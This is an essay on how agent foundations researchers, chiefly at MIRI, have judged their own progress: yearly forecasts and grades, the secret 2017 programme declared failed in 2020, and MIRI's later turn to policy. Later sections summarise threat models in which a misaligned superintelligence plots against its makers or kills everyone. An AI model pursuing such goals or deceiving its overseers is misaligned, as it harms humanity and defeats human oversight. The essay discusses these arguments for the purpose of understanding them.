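# How agent theory researchers have publicly assessed their own progress

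## What agent theory research is and how its authors report on it

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, including when the system is far more capable than they are. Agent foundations is the part of alignment research in which researchers look for a mathematical account of what agents are and how they reason, choose and hold goals. An agent here is anything that acts on its surroundings to bring something about, such as a chess program, a person, or perhaps a company or a bacterium. Researchers work on agent foundations mostly because they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, and doubt that its builders could justify trusting it without a mathematical account of agents.

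The field began as a named programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI published a technical agenda in 2014. It named the agenda "Agent Foundations" in 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda it was about to pursue in parallel, according to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). John Wentworth is an independent researcher who focuses on formalizing abstraction, according to his introduction on the interview podcast AXRP in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). The theorist Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning when the true environment may lie outside the reasoner's hypotheses.

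Engineers test most software and ship it, but Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that passing tests is not enough for a system smarter than its makers. They give the example of an evolutionary search algorithm tasked with producing an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified the oscillations of nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would not have revealed this. They argue that developers also need to know exactly what problem the system is meant to solve and exactly why it should be expected to solve it. Researchers can start on the first question before the system exists, but the second has to wait for it.

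Soares and Fallenstein take chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described the ideal solution as a search through a tree of possible moves. No computer can build the whole tree, but a programmer who understands the idea knows what a shortcut should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of the ideal solution for intelligence in general.

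### An agent inside the world it models

The central example is embedded agency, the problem of describing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agents* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) introduces the problem with two characters. Alexei plays a video game by watching the screen and pressing buttons, and he can hold every possible version of the game in his head. Emmy lives in the real world, which is larger than she is and made of the same material, and her own choices are among the facts about it.

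Theory already covers Alexei. In 2000 Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an idealized agent that picks its action at step $k$ by this rule:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1 \dots a_m)=o_1r_1 \dots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that might be the world. A universal computer $U$ runs it on the agent's actions $a$, and the program counts only if it outputs the observations $o$ and rewards $r$. A program of length $\ell(q)$ gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so simpler worlds count for more. The rest alternates between averaging over possible observations and rewards and choosing the best next action, up to the final step $m$.

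None of this applies to Emmy. The rule treats an action as an input to the world, and Emmy's world has no such input. The rule also requires the true world to be among the candidates. AIXI's candidates are all computable and AIXI is not, so none of them contains AIXI. To describe what is missing, Soares and Fallenstein ask which environments contain a given agent, what makes one of those environments simpler than another, and how to score the agent's performance. Answering each question requires a definition, and there is no conjecture to prove until someone supplies those definitions.

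The five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant (2019) work through in *Embedded Agency*, shows how badly the ordinary tools can go wrong. An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. The agent is a program that knows its own source code, and it searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the five I get $x$, and if I take the ten I get $y$". If it finds one with $x$ greater than $y$, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

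Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". Suppose $P$ has a proof. The agent, given enough time, finds it and takes the five. Then the first half of $P$ is true. The second half is true as well, since in logic an "if" with a false condition always holds, and the agent did not take the ten. So a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, and the agent can prove that much. Löb's theorem, a result of mathematical logic from 1955, covers exactly this case:

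$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

Here $\Box$ means "it is provable that". If one can prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, then one can prove $P$. The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the five dollars. More thinking time does not help. Neither does using probabilities, because an agent certain that it will not take the ten gives that action probability zero, which makes the expected value of taking the ten zero divided by zero.

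Anyone who knows some logic can check that argument on paper, but judging a proposed repair is much harder. It is easy to write a program that takes the ten, but the field wants an account of "what would happen if I did otherwise" that holds for agents in general. Experiments on existing AI systems help little, because Demski and Garrabrant do not predict that a real system will cause an accident by being "bad at counterfactuals". They worry that developers will build powerful optimizers using the wrong basic concepts. They compare agent foundations to science and most other alignment research to engineering, and proving a theorem of this kind does not lower any measurable error rate.

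Agent theory research can move very slowly. The most direct way to treat AIXI as part of its world is to have it predict its own actions by the same rules it uses for everything else. Twenty-five years after Hutter introduced AIXI, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that researchers had usually assumed this would fail, without proving it, and that nobody appeared to have analysed the idea in detail.

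Even a finished theory leaves the theory-practice gap, the work needed to make the theory work on real systems. In *The Plan* (2021), a statement of research strategy that he has updated yearly since, John Wentworth places most of the labour of understanding in that gap. He writes that if the theory does not work in practice, "then we're still confused". He also expects the gap to be very hard to cross only the first few times, as with transistors, where one working device made the next ones much easier. By this standard, which not all theorists apply to themselves, a theorem with no application yet is unfinished.

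### Three eras at MIRI

In a comment under *The Plan*, Scott Garrabrant divided MIRI's agent foundations work into three eras and named each after a researcher. The Eliezer era, after MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, ran from 2001 to 2013. The Benya era, after Benya Fallenstein, ran from 2014 to 2016, when MIRI produced the technical agenda. The Scott era, after Garrabrant himself, began in 2017 and includes *Embedded Agency*. Each era had an almost entirely different group of people doing the work. In 2017 MIRI also began a separate, mostly unpublished programme, which it judged in 2020 to have largely failed.

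Garrabrant thought the goal had nonetheless stayed the same. He wrote that MIRI studied agents that search for proofs because it was possible to establish things about them, and that it would have dropped them as too unlike real agents if it had cared about one particular kind of AI. Wentworth disagreed. He thought MIRI had mostly asked how to build an AGI with certain guarantees, and that understanding agents in general was secondary. He pointed out that nobody who wanted to know how a bacterium makes decisions would start with proof search.

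If MIRI was pursuing the same goal as Wentworth, its slow progress is evidence that the goal is hard to reach, and Wentworth has less reason to hope for faster progress. Garrabrant suggested that Wentworth should update on MIRI's lack of progress at least as much as if MIRI had worked on his exact question for half as long. Garrabrant did not think this was a large update, because he estimated that MIRI had averaged about four publicly visible researchers on the subject over the preceding decade. Wentworth accepted that. The two know the work well and endorse each other's research, but they needed a long exchange to agree on what a decade of results was evidence for.

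### A field without agreed standards

Both would call the field preparadigmatic, or something close to it. The word comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who used "paradigm" for the shared assumptions and exemplary solutions that let a group of scientists get on with their research. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a wiki entry from the agent foundations research group Dovetail, applies the term to a field with no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, but notes that people do broadly agree on the cluster of problems that need a paradigm. In *The Plan*, Wentworth writes that researchers, unlike people who launch satellites, do not know which questions matter most, which approximations work, what they can safely ignore, or how to split the problem into parts.

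> In a settled field, a stranger can place a new result.

Agent foundations has no shared standard for judging how significant a result is. In complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, researchers can tell roughly how significant a new lower bound is without looking at the author's name. Agent foundations also lacks a benchmark, a fixed set of problems on which one group could report a score and another could rerun the test.

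Peer review, which does some of this work in other sciences, does little of it in agent theory. MIRI has published at conferences and in an academic anthology, but Wentworth says in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* that he publishes most of his work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two web forums where readers vote and comment. More than a third of the works in the bibliography of *Embedded Agency* are blog or forum posts. Forum commenters can question a work closely, as in the exchange between Garrabrant and Wentworth, but no editor requires the author to answer them.

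There is also no agreed list of solved problems. The 2014 agenda named six topics, including logical uncertainty, which concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, a substantial result on this topic. Three years later, Demski and Garrabrant still listed logical uncertainty as an open problem, under one of four new headings, and described their list as largely a "refactoring" of the old one. This change may be justified, since a good partial answer often shows that the question was badly framed. But it means that outsiders can't track progress by checking off items on the 2014 list, and authors who report on progress must also choose how to measure it.

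### How the verdicts reach their readers

Researchers publish these assessments in several kinds of document. MIRI's blog has a strategy category that includes annual reviews, strategy updates and fundraising appeals. Wentworth posts a revised plan around December each year. Status papers such as *Embedded Agency* survey what nobody yet understands, and Kosoy and some other theorists report through lists of open problems.

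Other researchers, people considering joining the field, and donors read all of these. MIRI's review of 2018 opens by crediting the previous year's donors with enabling it to pursue the plans in its 2017 fundraising post. Wentworth lives on grants and put his income at about $90,000 a year. Each application takes him about a day to write, and he gets a decision in about a month. With such short applications, funders presumably rely a good deal on what an applicant has already posted publicly.

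This gives authors a reason to claim progress, but they also have reasons to play it down. The problems in the 2014 agenda were chosen partly because few people were working on them and ordinary AI research might never solve them, so an author who called them nearly solved would weaken the case for further grants. The admission "We are still deeply confused" is also an argument for more funding. Modesty can help applicants more directly too. In his essay on independent research, quoted in a 2022 linkpost, Wentworth expects the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants in this area, to look "very unkindly" on applicants who try to sound prestigious without doing useful work. None of this makes any particular verdict insincere, but a gloomy report deserves as much checking as a cheerful one. Readers tend to forget this because an admission of failure sounds as if it goes against the author's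 interests.

Since the field supplies no outside measure, the practical course is to hold each author to what that author said earlier. Four questions do most of the work:

1. Did the author state a target beforehand?
2. Could somebody else have checked whether the author met it?
3. Did the author come back to it later?
4. What changed as a result?

MIRI's 2017 fundraiser does well on the first three. It had a series of dollar targets, and MIRI reported that December that donations had passed the third and last target and had also reached a $300,000 cap on matching funds. MIRI's research goal, according to a 2018 strategy post, was to "resolve enough fundamental confusions" for humanity to think clearly about the technical risks of AI before the technology became catastrophic. MIRI stated this openly, and it is a target of a sort, but nobody had counted the confusions or said how many would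 be enough. Readers in later years could not have told whether MIRI was closer to the goal without asking MIRI.

The third question is needed because the first two miss cases where an author sets a checkable target and then writes next year's report about something else. A reader who sees only the latest post will not notice. The fourth is needed because an author can declare a line of research a failure and carry on with it under another name. Such a declaration tells donors very little, whereas outsiders can see when an author moves people or money to other work. A missed target is weak evidence of bad research in a field this young, where finding out that one asked the wrong question can be the best result of the year. It is better evidence about how reliable the author's forecasts are, and donors and new researchers have little else to go on when they decide whether to believe the next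 forecast.

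## MIRI's yearly reports and its 2020 verdict

MIRI forecast its research progress for 2015 to 2018 and later graded itself against the forecasts. Its chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, published the first grades in *2015 in Review* (2016), and MIRI continued the series in *2016 in Review* (2017). MIRI graded its progress as limited, weak-to-modest, modest, modest-to-strong or sizable, and from 2017 it also wrote the grades as numbers from 1 to 5.

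Among the problem areas, naturalized induction concerns how an agent should form beliefs about a world that contains it. Vingean reflection concerns how a system could have good reason to trust a successor smarter than itself. Researchers working on error tolerance look for designs that let people correct a system after making mistakes in building it. Value specification is the problem of getting the intended goals into the system. Each cell below gives the forecast first and the grade second.

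| Problem area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | modest / sizable | sizable / sizable | weak-to-modest / weak-to-modest |
| Decision theory | modest / modest | modest / modest | modest / modest |
| Vingean reflection | modest / modest | limited / modest-to-strong | limited / modest-to-strong |
| Error tolerance | modest / limited | modest / limited | limited / weak-to-modest |
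| Value specification | limited / limited | modest / weak-to-modest | limited / limited |

The grade depended on the largest technical result of the year, so a year with ten modest results would still be graded as modest, as MIRI explained in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017). The scale has no grade for a year without any progress.

Logical induction, the result behind the second "sizable", shows what the top grade could mean. MIRI wanted a reasoner's probabilities for mathematical statements to meet two requirements. If a computation cannot output both 3 and 7, the probabilities of those two outputs should add up to at most one, even if the reasoner cannot run the computation. And a reasoner that has seen enough digits of π should come to expect 8s and 3s equally often, even without a proof. In 2015 MIRI had a separate algorithm for each requirement, and the two seemed incompatible. In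 2016 Garrabrant showed that a single algorithm could meet both by treating probabilities like prices in a stock market that no trader can exploit. MIRI had stated the problem beforehand, and anyone with the training could read the proof.

The result also explains the biggest surprise in the table, a grade for Vingean reflection three steps above the forecast. MIRI had planned to spend less time on the topic in 2016 because the last big step dated from late 2012. Logical inductors then turned out to have reasonable confidence in their own beliefs without running into paradox. Error tolerance fell short of its forecast two years running. MIRI attributed the 2016 shortfall to the work still being very preliminary and to researchers spending much of the later part of the year writing up results. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director at the time, called the time spent on write-ups one of MIRI's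 main errors of the year, and MIRI planned to write fewer papers in 2017.

Over the three years, eight of the fifteen grades matched the forecast, four were higher and three were lower. That is a respectable record for basic research, but three of the eight matches were in decision theory, where neither the forecast nor the grade changed from year to year. Soares made the forecasts and he and Garrabrant assigned the grades, so nobody outside MIRI took part in either. In these posts, they did not define how large a result had to be to count as modest. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has given MIRI grants, reviewed five of MIRI's best results from 2015 and 2016 and judged the progress "relatively limited".

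MIRI sometimes pointed out facts that made its own record look worse. Garrabrant took over the forecasting in 2018 and sorted the research into new categories, putting most of Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value specification under "robust delegation". In 2016 MIRI had expected little progress in Vingean reflection and more in the other two areas, but the opposite happened. Merging the areas cancelled out these errors, leaving a forecast of 3 and a grade of 4. In *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), MIRI warned readers that the merger made it look more accurate than it had been, called the 2016 results "multiple prediction failures", and printed the old categories as well.

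MIRI was less careful elsewhere. In *2017 in Review* (2018), it listed its 2016 forecast for logical uncertainty and naturalized induction, by then renamed "embedded world-models", as 3. Three earlier posts had given it as 5 or "sizable". The 3 is probably a slip, but it makes MIRI appear to have beaten a forecast that it only met. Bourgon had also mentioned a goal of significant progress in five of the six focus areas. If "significant" means modest or better, MIRI managed four of the six in 2015 and the same four in 2016. In the 2016 review, Bourgon revisited several operational goals from mid-2015, such as growing to a ten-person research team, but not the research goal.

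The 2018 grades were the worst of the series. *2018 in Review* (2019) graded decision theory and robust delegation one step below forecast, embedded world-models two steps below, and the remaining two categories as forecast. MIRI noted that more of the year's research had stayed non-public than Garrabrant had expected when he made the forecasts. It warned readers not to take the grades as a measure of its overall progress, and registered no forecasts for 2019 because it could not predict what it would disclose.

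### The 2017 programme

The grades had never covered research that MIRI did not expect to make public soon, and from 2017 such research became its largest effort. In *2017 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI reported that its senior staff had come to expect AGI sooner. On average, its research staff thought AGI was moderately more likely to arrive before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. One reason was AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human players at Go without any large conceptual advance. MIRI therefore planned to explore some new and very preliminary directions, keep this work non-public at least through late 2017, and reassess in the fall.

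The public explanation came in November 2018. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, listed three themes:

- New low-level foundations for optimization, designed from the start to be transparent and alignable. They would be an alternative to gradient descent, the method behind modern neural networks, in which a computer adjusts a huge quantity of numbers step by step to reduce the system's errors. The alternative had to be as broadly applicable as gradient descent but did not have to be as fast or as easy to use.
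- Parts of cognition that people could understand as cognition, without going back to the older kind of AI in which programmers wrote symbolic rules by hand.
- Experiments on specific alignment problems deeper than any that researchers had previously put into a computational environment.

The ideas came from Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares. The work needed engineers as well as mathematicians, and MIRI wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. Fallenstein had begun a predecessor of the work about three years earlier, when nobody knew whether her intuitions would prove right. Soares now wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon", and some of his colleagues hoped that it might eventually lead to a way of tackling every basic problem in aligning an AI for limited tasks.

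A working replacement for gradient descent would be an obvious sign of success, but Soares gave no date for one and named no results to expect before it. In the meantime, MIRI wanted "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. For example, at ten he could make no sense of the idea that infinity plus eight is still infinity, and neither could the best mathematicians of 1700. At twenty he could, because he had learned the better concepts that later mathematicians worked out. Deconfusion is hard to use as a measure of progress because the person who has it is usually the first judge of whether it is real. Soares conceded that, for the moment, people would have to discern MIRI's progress mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. He added that MIRI had models of which short-term feats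 would indicate progress, but he did not say what those feats were.

Readers could not examine the abstract arguments either. Soares announced in the same post that MIRI's research was now "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them. One of his reasons was that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and MIRI could not tell in advance when it would. He contrasted interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, which makes the answer more trustworthy but does not speed up computers. Probability theory cannot sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. MIRI could safely publish an insight like interval arithmetic, but perhaps not one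 like probability theory.

He also thought secrecy improved the research. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they avoided whole areas of thought when they did not yet know whether an idea was safe to share, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time, and he doubted that outsiders got much from them. At least one reader found the argument about concentration persuasive and called the policy "quite sensible" in *On MIRI’s new research directions*.

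Soares also listed the drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, and would get less feedback from scientists elsewhere. Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial, and thought MIRI would probably feel the full effect of most of them.

After that, readers could judge MIRI's progress only from its own general impressions. In May 2019 MIRI described the previous year's progress on the new directions as "steady and significant", in line with high expectations, but significantly slower than it would have liked. It attributed part of the delay to the ordinary difficulties of developing software. In its December 2019 fundraiser post, MIRI (2019) quoted Soares as saying that progress that year had been "slower than expected" but that he had "a sense of steady progress". He said he felt less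 confused each week than the week before. As a hypothetical example of what gave him this feeling, he described noticing that order theory, a branch of mathematics about rankings and comparisons, was the right tool for three seemingly unrelated problems.

In the same statement, Soares said he had expected more exciting results by then, and he regretted how much of the time had gone into clearing up his own confusions and strengthening his frameworks. He now expected exciting results on central alignment obstacles "reasonably soon". He added that significant results in this kind of research could be years apart, so a quiet year did not prove much. That is reasonable, but it means that hardly any report from 2019 could have counted against the programme.

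MIRI's spending meanwhile grew from a little under $2.1 million in 2017 to just over $3.75 million in 2018 and around $6 million in 2019. At the end of 2017 it had set out to hire about ten research staff in two years. By December 2019 it had hired eight, and a ninth was due to start in February. It planned to add around ten more by the end of 2021 and asked donors for $1 million. Donors had no way of finding out whether the research the new staff had joined was working.

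### What Soares declared in 2020

A year later, Bourgon wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that MIRI had made limited progress on the research its leadership had been most excited about. In a statement included in that post (MIRI, 2020), Soares discussed the first of the three themes from 2018, the attempt to build practical foundations for alignable AI that did not depend on gradient descent. He wrote that it had "largely failed, in the sense that neither Eliezer nor I have sufficient hope" to keep their main efforts there.

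The second half of that sentence explains that Soares meant two people no longer had enough hope in the research to make it their main effort. He did not claim that anyone had refuted the theory or shown that the approach could not work, and he and many colleagues still had some hope in the theory behind it. A project can fail by this standard even without discouraging research results, if its leaders come to think that they have less time or that another project is more promising. MIRI's leaders do not seem to have found a more promising project, since they remained pessimistic about most of the alternatives too.

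Soares was unsure why the project had failed and named three possible causes: MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the domain, or flaws in the underlying theory. Each has different implications for future work. If MIRI executed a good idea badly, another group might succeed. If the domain is very hard, another attempt would need more people or more years. If the theory is wrong, nobody should repeat the attempt, and the flaw would be worth publishing. Because most of the work was private, outsiders could not tell which cause was responsible.

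He gave at least part of the reason for the loss of hope, which was that the work was going too slowly, given how far off he thought AGI might be and how hard he thought alignment was. He argued that researchers working to a deadline do better to drop a slow project for one with a real chance of shaping the first AGI systems. The verdict therefore depends on his timeline as well as on the research. Someone who expected AGI fifty years later could reasonably continue the work after seeing the same three years of results.

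MIRI's summary in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) was milder and did not use the word "failed". MIRI told subscribers that it had made "less concrete progress than we expected" and was scaling back the work.

The verdict changed what MIRI did. MIRI reported that some of the programme's staff were leaving because the new direction did not suit their skills. Others were trying to rescue the 2017 lines of research, and a third group had moved to different experiments. MIRI had not settled on a new strategy but described three possibilities, which it could combine. It might house a range of research approaches with some exchange between them, commit to an entirely new approach after a period of exploration, or carry ideas from the 2017 programme into later plans in another form.

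MIRI also held no formal fundraiser that winter, saying it would make its case to donors once its plans were more solid. It could afford to wait because it had received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other contributors. According to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024), it had still not held another formal fundraiser by the end of 2024, partly because of that support and partly because it had scaled back its alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022.

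MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, the top of its estimated range. Its point estimate had been $6.8 million. Most of the excess went on relocating staff and on COVID-19 precautions, so the overrun is not evidence about the research. MIRI did not plan to shrink much right away and expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021.

### Agent foundations continued

MIRI's 2020 statement covered only its new research directions, though people sometimes misread it as an admission that agent foundations had failed. In 2018 Soares had written that the problems of embedded agency remained a major focus and that MIRI was studying them in parallel with the new directions. In the same post as the 2020 statement, MIRI named Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new framework for thinking about agency, and Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism as its most interesting public work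 of the year. Garrabrant and Demski had added several subsections to *Embedded Agency*. Demski also listed a revised argument against causal decision theory, the view that an agent should judge an action by what it would cause, and called it "a large-ish decision theory result".

The confusion is easy to understand. Soares had told readers in 2018 that the new work addressed the same sort of problem from new angles, and that anyone not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by it either. Since MIRI kept the new work private, most of the research outsiders had seen was agent foundations, so a reader who learned that MIRI's main research had failed would naturally think of that.

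The verdict has some bearing on agent foundations, because MIRI pursued deconfusion both there and in the new work. MIRI had hoped that software and experiments would make the new work easier to speed up by hiring. If good engineers and a larger budget did not produce results fast enough, that is some reason to doubt that a few mathematicians would. But this inference is only about speed and does not count against the theorems. MIRI kept its agent foundations team for more than three years after the verdict. It eliminated the team in 2024 as part of a later change of strategy, as Abram Demski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*.

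### Candour without a milestone

Soares was probably being unusually candid. The programme rested partly on his own ideas and those of MIRI's founder, Yudkowsky. Twelve months earlier he had told donors to expect exciting results reasonably soon, and almost nobody outside MIRI could have contradicted him if he had said so again. He could also have described a change of emphasis, as organisations usually do, in gentler wording like the newsletter's. MIRI then moved staff and dropped its winter fundraiser. It already had more than $6 million, so dropping the fundraiser was less of a sacrifice than it might seem, but MIRI did not use the admission to ask for money either. Soares had little apparent reason to exaggerate the failure, so his statement is good evidence that he and Yudkowsky had really lost hope.

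MIRI's 2020 admission is weak evidence about the research itself. MIRI had published no milestone for the programme, so readers could not tell whether it had missed one narrowly, missed it badly, or given up too early. Because the work was secret, MIRI did not have to make the admission, and outsiders could not check it. Readers can check Soares's forecasts, two of which were too optimistic. He wrote in November 2018 that nobody at MIRI expected the research to die soon, but two years later he and Yudkowsky had given it up as their main effort. In December 2019 he expected exciting results, but by December 2020 he had not regained hope. Outsiders can judge these forecasts without seeing the private work, but only because Soares stated plainly how it had turned out.

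MIRI could reasonably argue that a milestone, such as a particular theorem by a particular date, would have been a mistake. Soares believed that precisely naming the alignment problem was half the battle, and a group that does not yet know the right question may choose a target that later proves irrelevant. Pressure to hit that target could then pull researchers away from better ideas. The argument is much weaker against rough forecasts, because MIRI had been making those for agent foundations since 2015, on problems just as confusing, and had publicly admitted when they failed. It could have graded the 2017 programme on the same five-word scale. Saying that it had expected modest progress and made limited progress would have revealed no technical secrets, and donors would have known before the 2019 fundraiser how far behind the work was.

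## MIRI's later view that alignment theory will not be ready in time

In 2020 MIRI's leaders lost hope in one of their own programmes, and over the next few years they came to think that nobody else would learn how to align a smarter-than-human AI in time either. In *MIRI’s 2024 End-of-Year Update*, MIRI wrote that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", both at MIRI and in the wider field. The public statements leading up to this conclusion differ on what was behind schedule and why.

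Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the first of these assessments in September 2021, in a text chat with mostly anonymous participants that MIRI published that November. He called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out "through hard work alone". He wrote that people could still hope for "a miracle that violates some aspect of my background model" and prepare to use it. He was judging the whole field's work against the speed of AI development. For example, he thought well of Chris Olah's research into what happens inside neural networks, but expected it to deliver far too little, far too late, to show whether an AGI was plotting against its makers.

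On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". The date let readers take it as a joke, but the pessimism was real. He wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment and at least knew it, and that he expected no rival approach to work before an AI company destroyed the world. He proposed that people measure their work by how much it raised humanity's log odds of survival. If $p$ is the chance of survival, that quantity is

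$$\log_2 \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Doubling the odds adds one bit. Going from one chance in a thousand to roughly two in a thousand adds as much as going from one in three to one in two, so work still counts when the situation is nearly hopeless. A drawback of using this to measure research progress is that nobody can observe the probability $p$.

Two months later, in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky gave more than forty reasons to expect disaster. He thought alignment was possible in principle, and that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that actually work. But scientists usually find such ideas by trying things that fail, and he expected the first serious failure with a superintelligence to kill everyone. After two decades, he was still the one writing the list, and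 he took this as a sign that nobody else could have written it unprompted.

### Soares's review of other people's plans

In July 2022 Nate Soares published *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He reviewed other researchers' proposals, often by inventing a conversation with the researcher, and argued that most did not address the central difficulty, which he called the "sharp left turn".

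Soares expected many of the later gains in AI capability to come from something other than gradient descent, the series of small adjustments by which engineers train current systems. Most of what modern people can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than from their genes, and an AI might also pick up abilities that its training never directly shaped. Even if each training adjustment made the AI a little better behaved, these abilities would make it much more capable without making it any better aligned. Similarly, evolution selected people for having children, but they invented birth control once they were clever enough.

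Soares judged the field's choice of problems against the difficulty of alignment, and his criticism depended little on the speed of AI development. If researchers are working on the wrong problems, another fifty years would not help unless they changed direction. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thought Olah's work was real but too slow.

### The 2024 strategy update

MIRI made both complaints in its 2024 Mission and Strategy Update. Malo Bourgon, who had become chief executive when Soares moved to president, wrote that the field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. He said humanity's understanding of how to align smarter-than-human systems was far below what the task probably required, and that most researchers were either working on something else or assuming the main difficulties away. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) reported that MIRI was more pessimistic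 about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments to stop frontier AI development. Its top priority was now public communication and policy.

MIRI also believed that less time remained. In a fall 2023 poll answered by most of its researchers, the median estimate of the time until AGI was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one outlier at 52. According to MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected, and those staff now found it more plausible that companies could reach world-destroying AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms.

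MIRI had begun the change before announcing it. It started scaling back alignment research in late 2020 and turned to governance and raising awareness in 2023. That November, *Written statement* (Bourgon, 2023), submitted to a US Senate forum, still described MIRI as studying the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe.

### The argument and what it leaves out

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) is its fullest short statement of the danger. Together with the strategy update, it yields this argument:

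1. AI progress will not stop at human level. AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about Go to beating any human player in three days. MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.
2. A superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones if its makers used anything like present methods.
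3. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, so its makers would get no second attempt.
4. Preventing this takes far more understanding than anyone has, and researchers at MIRI and elsewhere are not on course to gain it before companies build superintelligence.
5. So if development continues, the expected outcome is human extinction.

The conclusion follows well enough from the premises. Only the fourth is a verdict on alignment research, and the rest are claims about AI.

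If alignment theory will not be ready in time, the world has a strong reason to stop developing superintelligence, but that doesn't settle what a small research nonprofit should do. Suppose alignment needs $N$ more years of research and superintelligence is $T$ years away. The theory will be ready in time only if $N \le T$. Researchers try to lower $N$, while people who campaign for a halt try to raise $T$. If $N$ is 40 and $T$ is 9, a research programme that halved $N$ would still finish eleven years late. A treaty that delayed superintelligence by five years would also be too short, which is why MIRI asks for a very long halt. But the two kinds of work help each other, because the research programme would reduce the halt needed from thirty-one years to eleven. Someone could therefore accept all of MIRI's premises and still keep a theory team.

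To move from this argument to its new strategy, MIRI also had to believe that governments could be persuaded to stop AI development, and that its staff would do more good by persuading them than by doing research. Yudkowsky had argued against the first belief in 2022. He listed among his reasons for expecting disaster that people could not simply decide against building AGI, because computer chips were everywhere and knowledge of the algorithms kept spreading. Bourgon wrote that MIRI, too, had until recently put much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement.

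The reaction of the public and politicians had changed MIRI's mind. In early 2023 Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium in *TIME*, and his article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week. At the Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario. Bourgon said MIRI would not have predicted this at the start of the year. MIRI could observe that it had been wrong and admit it, which it can seldom do about research. Bourgon still thought policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but all the other plans he knew of looked even less likely to succeed.

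So the shift rests on a comparison between two approaches that each had a small chance of success, and MIRI had much more experience with the one it was moving away from. One staff member dissented in a footnote to the update. This person supported a short-term push for regulation but thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage after that, and wanted more technical work aimed at government advisers and decision makers at the companies.

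Campaigning for a halt could also do harm if the halt never comes. The writer Scott Alexander raises this objection against people who call on AI companies and their employees to stop unilaterally. Zvi Mowshowitz summarises it in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*: many actions that raise the chance of a global pause lower the chance of surviving without one. The objection applies only in part to MIRI, which seeks an international agreement. MIRI also sees little to lose, because its governance team compared several possible futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) and judged that all of them except an internationally prepared halt carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. That judgment again depends on the fourth premise, because a halt is the only acceptable path only if alignment research has very little chance without it.

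### Enhancing people before attempting alignment

Soares and Yudkowsky go further than Bourgon's general statement. Both think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They want people to enhance human intelligence first, for example by uploading (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer), and then have the resulting smarter people work out alignment. On this view, a better-run MIRI with more money would probably have failed too, because people currently lack the ability to do the work.

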